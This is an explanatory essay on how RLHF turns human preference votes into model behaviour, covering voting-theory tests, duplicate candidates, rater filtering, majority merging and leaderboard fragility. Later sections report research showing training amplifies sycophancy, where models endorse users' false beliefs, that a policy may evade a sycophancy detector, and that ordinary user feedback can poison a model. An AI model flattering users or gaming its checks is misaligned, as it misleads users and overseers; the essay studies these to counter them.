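Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has several tests for a voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply four of them to reward models:

- Majority consistency: if more than half of the raters rank a response first, it must come first.
- Condorcet consistency: if one response beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, it must come first. Such a response is called the Condorcet winner.
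- Pairwise majority consistency: if the head-to-head majorities form a complete ranking, the rule must return that ranking.
- Pareto optimality, or unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, it must rank higher.

The reward model fails the first three tests with just these three replies. The gentle reply is the first choice of 60% of raters and beats each of the others 60 to 40. Head-to-head majorities rank the replies gentle, blunt, curt, but the reward model ranks them blunt, gentle, curt. It passes only the unanimity test, because it ranks the blunt reply above the curt one, as every rater does.

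In work that Halpern and colleagues survey, Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model can fail even that test when it cannot score each response freely. They studied linear reward models, which score a response by adding up its features with fixed weights. Developers can build one by training a single layer on top of an unchanged language model.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model can score replies only by their length, and that all raters prefer a 60-word reply to a 50-word one, and either of these to a 150-word one. The two comparisons with the 150-word reply influence the fit most because they involve large differences in length, so the model learns to score shorter replies higher. It then scores the 50-word reply above the 60-word one, although every rater preferred the 60-word one.

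Real reward models have far more features, which makes such a crude mistake less likely, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of model. Perfect agreement among raters is rare in practice, but the result matters because such agreement is the strongest signal raters can give, and every standard voting rule follows it.

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well despite failing these tests because each comparison usually has only one label. If every pair of responses has exactly one label, each response wins either 0% or 100% of the time against each rival, so its Borda score reflects its number of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons must then come first. They prove that, under this assumption, a freely fitted reward model meets both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

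The "majority" in this proof is the single label recorded for each pair, which may not match what most raters prefer. Suppose a different rater, picked at random, labels each of the three pairs in the example. The gentle reply wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the blunt reply wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle in which each reply beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same score. The reward model follows the labels every time, but it ranks the gentle reply, the Condorcet winner among all raters, first in only 36% of cases.

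If one person labels all three pairs consistently, the reward model learns that person's ranking, so the gentle reply wins 60% of the time. This setup is closer to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose raters ranked four to nine outputs at once. But over thousands of similar prompts, the individual labels may average out to roughly the pooled shares, and the reward model would again learn the Borda ranking.

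Xiao and colleagues call this guarantee "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. It disappears if developers start buying several labels per pair, although replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting would restore it. With one label per pair, the reward model can also fail the unanimity test. If the labels on three responses form a cycle, the model gives all three the same score, even though all the labels on each pair agree.

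### How much satisfaction the ranking can lose

Failing a majority test isn't necessarily bad for users, because votes don't record how much people care. Suppose each rater could value a reply on a scale from 0 to 1. Both of the following sets of values produce exactly the rankings in the example:

| | Gentle | Blunt | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Case 1: the 40% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
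| Case 1: average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Case 2: the 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Case 2: the 40% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Case 2: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Choosing the blunt reply halves average satisfaction in case 1 but raises it by more than half in case 2. The votes are the same in both cases, so the reward model picks the blunt reply each time, and no other method could distinguish the cases using these votes alone.

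Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score is the average of a response's percentile position in each rater's own ordering. Two raters who rank a reply first therefore add the same amount to its score, even if one finds it life-changing and the other only slightly prefers it. They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Leaving the grants out slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Counting the strength of preferences would help these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

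They also identify conditions under which pooled votes do rank responses by average value. Raters' differences from the average must be random and have the same spread for every response. This might roughly hold for ordinary variation in taste, but it fails when some replies divide people much more than others, as the gentle reply does here.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large this loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the largest ratio, over all possible populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In case 1, which is one such population, the ratio for the blunt reply is 0.60 / 0.30, or 2.

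In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user assigns every response x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ( η · ( u(x) − u(y) ) ). The larger η is, the more reliably users choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write η as β, which in RLHF usually refers to the KL penalty.) With η at 5, a user who values one response 0.2 higher than another picks it 73% of the time, and a user who values it a full point higher picks it 99% of the time.

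Their bounds assume unlimited comparisons. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as η grows:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between (1 − o(1)) · η and the order of η² | can grow exponentially with η, or have no bound in terms of η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | (½ + o(1)) · η | (½ + o(1)) · η |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least (½ + o(1)) · η | at least (½ + o(1)) · η |

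The last row applies even to the best possible method. For η = 5, the exact version of the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee every population more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility. Distortion grows with η because highly decisive people choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot, so their choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback does as well as any method can on this measure. It looks for a policy whose responses do best in head-to-head votes against its strongest rival policy, without giving each response a single score. Of the three replies to the loan question, it would choose the gentle one, which beats both others. When the majorities form a cycle, it mixes several responses.

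RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. The policy then has to trade responses off against one another, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as the order, but the Borda result guarantees only the order. Without that limit, only the order matters, because the policy can always write the top-ranked response. The case with no bound arises when the developer doesn't choose the two responses in a pair independently of each other.

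These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real users resemble the populations that produce them. They also analyze one prompt at a time and assume the policy can learn any mix of responses. But they show that even unlimited honest votes cannot guarantee that the trained model will satisfy people on average. They note that the same issue affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by pooling users' votes in a Bradley–Terry model.

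### Near-duplicate candidates

Developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in slightly different words. The number of versions of each answer depends on the model and has little to do with what people want, but it affects the Borda scores because it changes how often other answers are compared against that kind of answer.

Suppose raters treat different wordings of the same reply as equally good, so each wording wins half of its comparisons with the others. With the same 60–40 split among raters, the winner depends on the number of versions:

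| Gentle versions | Blunt versions | Curt versions | Borda score, gentle | Borda score, blunt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Blunt |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Gentle |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Gentle |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Blunt |

In the third row, extra versions of the blunt reply make it lose because they reduce the share of comparisons that involve the curt reply, the only rival the blunt reply always beats.

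Voting theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate cannot change the result. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to text, where copies are rarely exact. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if, after a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same score and the scores of all the other responses barely change. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense.

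They argue that this matters for everyday data collection as well as for security. A developer whose method is sensitive to clones has to check for near-duplicates each time the dataset grows. Anyone able to add candidates could deliberately shift the scores without voting.

The remedy from Procaccia and colleagues gives each response a weight and multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two responses. To set the weights, a developer represents each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four versions of the same reply share one region and split its weight, while an unusual reply has a region to itself. The researchers prove that this makes the method robust, as long as raters' preferences change only gradually between similar responses.

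The weights prevent accidental duplicates from changing which reply wins, but the result can still depend on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure gives the gentle, blunt and curt replies a third of the space each, the blunt reply wins, however many versions of each there are. If it gives the curt reply less than a fifth, the gentle reply wins.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on answers to one prompt, with language models as the raters. They compared a dataset with extra clones to one without. The clones changed the standard method's scores significantly more than the weighted method's. This supports the theory, but a test with one prompt and no human raters is little evidence of how often duplicates change the winner in real training data.

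### Candidates too alike to show disagreement

Candidate replies can also be so similar that raters cannot express what they want. Someone who would like a religious reply to a message about grief cannot ask for one by choosing between two secular replies. Their vote will record some minor preference about wording, and hiring more people like them will not reveal that they wanted a religious reply.

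Zhang and colleagues examined this problem before building the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing help, and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to express different values, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default reply. The main analysis used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with personal freedom ("self-expression").

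People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the other end of the scales.

The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which left out every choice of the default Llama reply, so it doesn't count the times people preferred what a model already offered. It also relies on a judge based on GPT-4o to place the models' replies on the scales, and that judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

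The same lean limits what preference data can contain. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably raise these figures. Asking it to write four replies together "that represent diverse values" raised them to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

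The researchers next tested whether models could learn these values through training, using prompts from PRISM and two Llama models. They compared three sets of replies: PRISM's original replies from 21 models, replies that a single model wrote independently, and replies that a single model wrote together when asked for variety. The GPT-4o judge chose the reply that best fitted a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models trained on either set of independent replies expressed the target value more than the original model only about half the time, close to chance. Models trained on the replies written together did so about 70–90% of the time, so a single model asked for variety produced more useful candidates than 21 models sampled separately.

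The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows whether models can learn a consistent preference from the candidate replies, not how human raters would vote. But it does separate the effect of the candidates from that of the crowd, because the judge applied the same standard throughout and only the replies it chose from changed.

In Community Alignment, human raters chose among four replies at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three replies came from negatively correlated sampling and one was Llama's default. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The dataset includes a group of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

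More varied candidates reveal more of the differences between raters, but a developer who pools the votes into one reward model will still rank the replies by something close to their Borda scores. Asking a model for replies that express diverse values changes how often each kind of reply appears in the comparisons, so it can change which reply wins, as adding the curt reply did.

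## Where a majority grows between the raters and the trained model

When raters split 60 to 40 in favour of the gentle reply about the brother's loan, the trained model may write that reply far more than 60% of the time. Developers often remove raters who look unreliable, merge several ratings of the same pair into one label, and then train the model to earn high scores. Each of these steps can enlarge the majority, even when every rater is honest and the pool is a fair sample of users.

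The effect is easiest to see with only two replies, because a Borda score is then a share of the votes and no third reply can change the winner.

### Screening out unusual raters

Some paid raters click through as fast as they can to collect the fee. Researchers call them spammers, and a common way to find them uses only the ratings. The developer scores each rater on how well their answers match everyone else's, then drops the lowest scorers.

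Filtering raters by how often they agree with each other works badly when honest people disagree. If 100 raters compare many pairs of replies that differ in tone, and 60 always choose the gentle reply while 40 always choose the blunt one, each member of the majority agrees with 59 of the other 99 raters, and each member of the minority with only 39. Someone who clicked at random would agree with any other rater about half the time, so the filter would score the random clicker as more reliable than any of the 40 honest dissenters.

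If the developer drops the ten lowest-scoring people, all ten come from the minority. That leaves 60 raters against 30, a majority of 67%, and the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.69. Dropping twenty raises the majority to 75% and the gap to 1.10. A larger pool doesn't prevent this, because dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of 10,000 raters also leaves a majority of 67%. Real raters who differ over tone agree about much else, though, so a real filter would rarely separate the minority from the majority this precisely.

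Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on real ratings in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, and found only two among the 22 they considered. One collects judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations, and the other is a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their experience of crowdwork.

| | DICES-350 (chatbot safety) | Mechanical Turk survey |
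|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 123 | 207 |
| Ratings per person | 350 | 16 |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| People marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

They compared three ways of filtering out raters with removing raters at random. MACE assumes that every item has one correct answer and that a rater either gives it or spams, and it estimates how often each rater spams. CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by that rater's agreement with the combined label, and it penalises disagreement less on items where raters generally disagree. The third filter averages each rater's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people that allows for chance.

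On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter ever separated spammers from honest raters more accurately than keeping everyone did. On DICES-350, MACE and the kappa filter were more accurate than keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at 2–4%. Even a developer who knew that 15% of the pool were spammers would remove too many people by filtering out 15%.

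Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average among the honest raters. They recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, because beyond that point every filter pushed the averages further from those of the honest raters. Most filters also made the remaining answers less varied, and CrowdTruth did this most.

The filters failed partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than the honest raters. In a test with simulated spammers, all three filters did well against those who answered at random. Against those who always gave the most common answer, only MACE succeeded, and only on DICES-350. Spammers who always give the most common answer often agree with other raters, so a filter based on agreement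 scores them highly.

These results come from only two datasets, and some of the spam labels may be wrong because the original researchers had to infer who was spamming. Neither dataset includes evidence of how a filter affects a trained model. But the results suggest that developers should look beyond the ratings, for instance at how long a person spends on each item or how they answer questions with a known answer. Those checks can catch a careless rater without relying on agreement with other raters. A developer can also screen for agreement before any work begins, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

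### Merging several ratings into one label

Developers who collect several ratings per item often keep only the majority's choice. The case for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem. If n people (an odd number) vote independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that their majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

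The formula applies even when there is no right answer. If p is the share of people who prefer the gentle reply, P(n) is the chance that a majority of n randomly chosen raters picks it. When p is 0.6, three raters all choose the gentle reply with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The merged label therefore favours the gentle reply about 65% of the time.

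| Ratings per item | Merged labels that favour the gentle reply | Reward gap the labels imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 11 | 75% | 1.12 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

A reward model trained on many such prompts, each with one merged label, would learn from the labels in the bottom row that almost everyone wants gentle replies. If the same people are in the minority each time, they make up 40% of the pool, but the merged label matches their preference on 2% of the prompts.

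The effect of crowd size depends on whether the developer adds raters or adds ratings per item. Adding raters while keeping one rating per item leaves the labels at 60–40. Adding ratings per item increases the majority's share of the labels if the developer merges the ratings by majority vote. If the developer trains the reward model on every rating, the reward gap stays at 0.41 and the extra ratings only make the estimate more precise.

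It may seem that a cleverer merging rule could avoid the problem while still treating everyone fairly. A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 limits the options. It concerns rules that turn votes on two options into a win for one of them or a tie, and it sets three conditions:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
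- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins outright.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all three. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. When the numbers are equal, switching every vote leaves the same count, so neutrality requires a tie. An extra vote breaks the tie in favour of the side that gained it, and further votes for that side cannot undo the win.

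A developer who wants to avoid majority rule must therefore drop one of the theorem's conditions or stop asking for a single winner. Giving experts more weight violates anonymity, and requiring two-thirds of raters to approve a risky reply violates neutrality. The theorem doesn't apply to keeping every vote or training on "60%" instead of "gentle", because neither method picks a winner. It also doesn't apply to using one randomly chosen rater's answer, which preserves the 60–40 split on average but discards the other ratings.

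### What the merging rule did to trained models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several rules for merging the same human ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. An uncensored model had written the responses, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 people per response.

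About a quarter of the people recruited were not included in the final sample. The researchers dropped those who failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes, or showed signs of rushing, such as giving the same rating on all five qualities. Only the last check depended on how people rated the responses, and after screening, raters still differed in about 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' output from 0 to 1.

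| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one randomly chosen rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting discards the information about safety in raters' disagreement.

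A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the rules left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as merging them, and keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the dataset. But the amount of data cannot explain the whole result, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

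Averaging may have worked best because of the five-point scale. If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, the average reflects all three ratings, but no rating has a majority. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. With about three raters and five possible answers, ties must have been common, so the "majority vote" was often just one person's rating, chosen at random. That would explain why it did about as well as choosing a rater at random. The experiment is therefore a weak test of majority voting among 11 or 101 people.

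A finer rating scale also helped. When the researchers converted the ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral answers, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.198. This fits the earlier finding that graded answers contain information that yes-or-no answers lose, although dropping the neutral answers also shrank the dataset.

How the ratings were merged mattered more than who gave them. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower for men than for women. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while replacing majority voting with the full set of ratings made a difference of 0.084. Raters also disagreed within each group, where agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

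All these comparisons measured how toxic the models became, so the study doesn't show whether any of them reproduced the spread of opinion among the raters. A model can become less toxic while still ignoring a minority. The study also used GPT-4o-mini's scores in place of human judgement, though two experts agreed with them about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

### Training the policy on a small lead

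Even if a developer keeps every honest rater and every rating, a small β can still enlarge the majority in the last stage of training. With two replies, the formula for the ideal policy becomes

new odds = starting odds × exp( reward gap / β ).

For a 60–40 split, the multiplier is (60/40)^(1/β). The following table gives the share of gentle replies after training, for three starting models.

| β | Starts at 20% gentle | Starts at 50% gentle | Starts at 80% gentle |
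|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' split of opinion in only one cell, where the starting model is evenly balanced and β is exactly 1. When β is large, the trained model keeps the starting model's tendencies. A small β makes it strongly favor the majority's choice, even if the majority is slim. If raters split 51 to 49 and β is 0.01, an evenly balanced starting model is trained to write the majority's choice 98% of the time.

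The earlier steps also enlarge the majority. Dropping ten dissenters from the pool of 100 raises it from 60% to 67%, and taking the majority of three ratings per item raises it again to 74%. If β is 0.5 and the policy starts out equally likely to write either reply, the trained policy writes the gentle reply 89% of the time, compared with 69% if the developer had skipped those two steps.

Some developers instead use the reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies and delivers the one with the highest score. The size of the lead doesn't matter, because only the order of the scores determines which reply is delivered. If the model writes gentle and blunt replies equally often and N is 4, users get a gentle reply 94% of the time, since they get a blunt one only when all four attempts are blunt. That is true whether raters split 90–10 or 51–49, as long as the reward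 model ranks gentle replies above blunt ones.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores what the minority wants, preference collapse. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better ratings would not prevent it. Stopping training early reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because training still optimizes for the wrong target. Replacing the KL penalty with other standard measures of distance from the starting model doesn't remove it either.

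Their solution is to change what the penalty measures. The policy maximises

E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ],

where the second term replaces the KL penalty. It is larger for unlikely replies, so the policy gains by spreading its probability over many replies. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another must not improve the total, which means that r(x, y) − log π(y|x) has to be the same for every reply. It follows that π(y|x) is proportional to exp( r(x, y) ). For two replies with a gap of 0.41, that gives 60% and 40%, whatever the starting model did.

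This objective causes problems when applied to every possible string of text, because each string gets some probability and gibberish vastly outnumbers sensible replies. In the 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted it to responses that resemble natural language. They trained two models with this version and measured how far each ended up from the preferences in its reward model, where zero would be a perfect match. The distance was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

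Both models are small and old, and much of the mismatch remained. The method also matches the policy to the reward model rather than to the raters, so if a developer had merged 101 ratings per item by majority vote, the policy would write the gentle reply 98% of the time.

Matching the split among raters can also please fewer users than always following the majority. Suppose 60% of users, like 60% of raters, prefer gentle replies, the rest prefer blunt ones, and the model cannot tell them apart. A model that always writes gentle replies pleases 60% of users. A model that writes gentle replies 60% of the time and blunt ones 40% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The case for matching is stronger when someone uses the model to learn what people think. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90–10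 split and a 20–80 split among customers call for different decisions.

### How training can amplify agreement with the user

The same arithmetic applies to any habit that raters slightly favour, including agreement with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes that habit stronger. For any measurable feature g of a response, such as whether it endorses the user's false belief, they prove that the ideal trained policy changes its average by

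Cov( g(x, y), exp( r(x, y)/β ) ) / Z(x).

The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses to the prompt, and Z(x) is the average of exp( r(x, y)/β ) over those responses. (Like Halpern and colleagues, they write β for the inverse of the β used here.) The feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that responses with the feature tend to have higher exponential weights. When training pressure is weak, sycophancy grows if responses that agree with the false belief score higher on average than responses that correct it.

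Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Training raises the rate to 41% with a β of 1, and to 76% with a β of 0.25. If the model starts out endorsing the mistake only 1% of the time, a β of 1 raises the rate to just 1.6%, so a model that already corrects the mistake almost every time is much less exposed.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Endorsements have the higher average, so gentle training with a β of 10 raises their share in an evenly balanced model from 50% to about 51%. With a β of 1, training favours the rare high-scoring corrections so strongly that endorsements fall to about 15%. Developers therefore can't always predict the result of heavy training from average scores.

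Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores for agreement to the raters. They pair every response that agrees with every response that corrects, convert the share of raters who prefer agreement in each pair into log-odds, and take the average. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model favours agreement exactly when this average is positive.

This bias favors replies that agree with whatever the user has said. Even on the same topic, it can raise the score of a reply that agrees with a conservative and of one that agrees with a liberal. A developer could balance the rater pool perfectly between conservatives and liberals and still train a model that flatters users, because balancing the pool doesn't cancel out a preference for agreement that both groups share.

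Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer to see it confirmed. If they are right, ratings such as the thumbs-up clicks used in the GPT‑4o update would be more prone to this bias, because they came from the users who had asked the questions.

They did test how common the problem is in existing reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, either as a hesitant suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

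They then used best-of-N sampling to see whether the scores predicted behaviour. Choosing from more candidates made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the link between scores and behaviour, but weaker evidence about the raters, because the experiment started from finished reward models and did not vary the human judgements behind them.

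The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief, with

λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) ).

Here m₁ is the average of exp( r(x, y)/β ) over the starting model's endorsements, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example where endorsements scored 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5, and the trained model endorses the mistake 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, this one is closest to the policy ordinary training would produce.

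The penalty only stops the habit from growing, so the original 30% remains. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers have not trained a model with their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar penalty.

### When a developer wants the majority to grow

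On the other 60–70% of prompts in that experiment, optimisation pushed the model towards the truth. A chatbot should not give the wrong date for a treaty 40% of the time because 40% of raters misremembered it. If most raters are right and their mistakes are independent, majority voting and a small β both turn a weak signal into a dependable answer. The same applies to some safety questions. If 90% of raters reject a reply that explains how to poison someone, a developer will want the model to refuse every time, rather than 90% of the time.

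Amplification does harm when most raters share a mistake, as with sycophancy, or when the minority isn't mistaken. Developers can't identify these cases from the votes alone. A 60–40 split over the date of a treaty produces the same reward gap as a 60–40 split over how kindly to refuse a brother's request, so training treats them identically. To handle them differently, a developer needs other information, such as questions with known answers or raters' reasons for their choices, and has to decide before training which disagreements to settle and which to keep.

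## How far one person can move the result

Merging ratings and training hard on them both enlarge any lead the raters produce, so it matters how much of that lead can come from one person. In a vote between two replies, this depends on how many other people voted. If six raters prefer the gentle reply about the brother's loan and four prefer the blunt one, the gentle reply leads by ln(6/4), or 0.41. A seventh vote raises its lead to ln(7/4), or 0.56. At 600 to 400 the lead is also 0.41, but one more vote for the gentle reply adds less than 0.002.

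If a reply already has a votes, another vote raises its lead by

ln( (a + 1) / a ) ≈ 1/a.

Collecting a hundred times as many votes therefore cuts one person's influence on the result to about a hundredth of what it was, but cuts random scatter only to a tenth.

The last stage of training divides the lead by β, which enlarges everyone's contribution. If β is 0.1, a seventh vote for the gentle reply out of eleven votes multiplies the trained model's odds of writing that reply by (7/6)^10, or about 4.7, whereas a 601st vote out of 1,001 raises the odds by less than 2%.

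A large crowd gives much less protection against one rater's influence when the vote is close and only the order of the scores matters. Suppose 1,001 raters split 501 to 500 for the gentle reply, and the developer uses best-of-N sampling with four candidates from a model that is equally likely to produce either kind of reply. Users get a gentle reply 94% of the time. If one rater in the majority switches sides, that falls to 6%.

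### Few ratings where they count

The number in the formula is the number of votes on a single question, which can be tiny even in a huge dataset. Many developers collect one rating per item, so a single rater decides each label. Training the reward model on other prompts dilutes that rater's influence, but only if other people rated similar prompts.

A large crowd also fails to dilute one person's bias when a few people do much of the work, as on WebGPT, where the top five of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. Suppose 1,000 comparisons pit a gentle reply against a blunt one, and one contractor judges 100 of them, always choosing the blunt reply. The others favor the gentle reply 540 to 360. Adding the one contractor's votes makes the total 540 to 460 and cuts the gentle reply's lead in log-odds from 0.41 to 0.16, a drop of more than half. If all five top contractors had always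 chosen the blunt reply, the other 51 would have had to choose the gentle one almost unanimously to outvote them.

When a topic has few comparisons, even a rater who contributes little to the dataset can decide the result. For example, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons might include only 20 about a rare illness. If one rater with strong views on the illness judges eight of these and always prefers bolder advice, while the other raters split the remaining twelve 8 to 4 in favour of cautious advice, bolder advice wins 12 to 8. That rater supplied 0.008% of the dataset and reversed what the model learns about the illness. The rater may have meant no harm, and a developer who checked only each rater's share of the whole dataset would see nothing unusual.

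Users can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that feedback of a kind one ordinary user can give lastingly changed the output of models with 7 billion parameters when it made up 200 of 2,000 training examples, or 10%. In a popular product, 200 examples would be a far smaller share of the total. But the paper cites research by Souly and colleagues suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for users' ratings, which is uncertain, collecting more feedback would protect a model less than the smaller share suggests.

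### Two votes on a leaderboard

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 human votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for the smallest set whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Dropping just two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Dropping three was enough to change which models made the top five.

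Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again from scratch. Because they refitted the scores, the changes they report are real, but they may have missed others.

Both decisive votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, one by the model ranked 43rd and one by the model ranked 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's pull on the scores depends on the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its score down with a force of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a defeat by an equal. The votes that disagree most with the others therefore have the most influence, whether they come from an expert who noticed something or from somebody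 who clicked the wrong button.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on other leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
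| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

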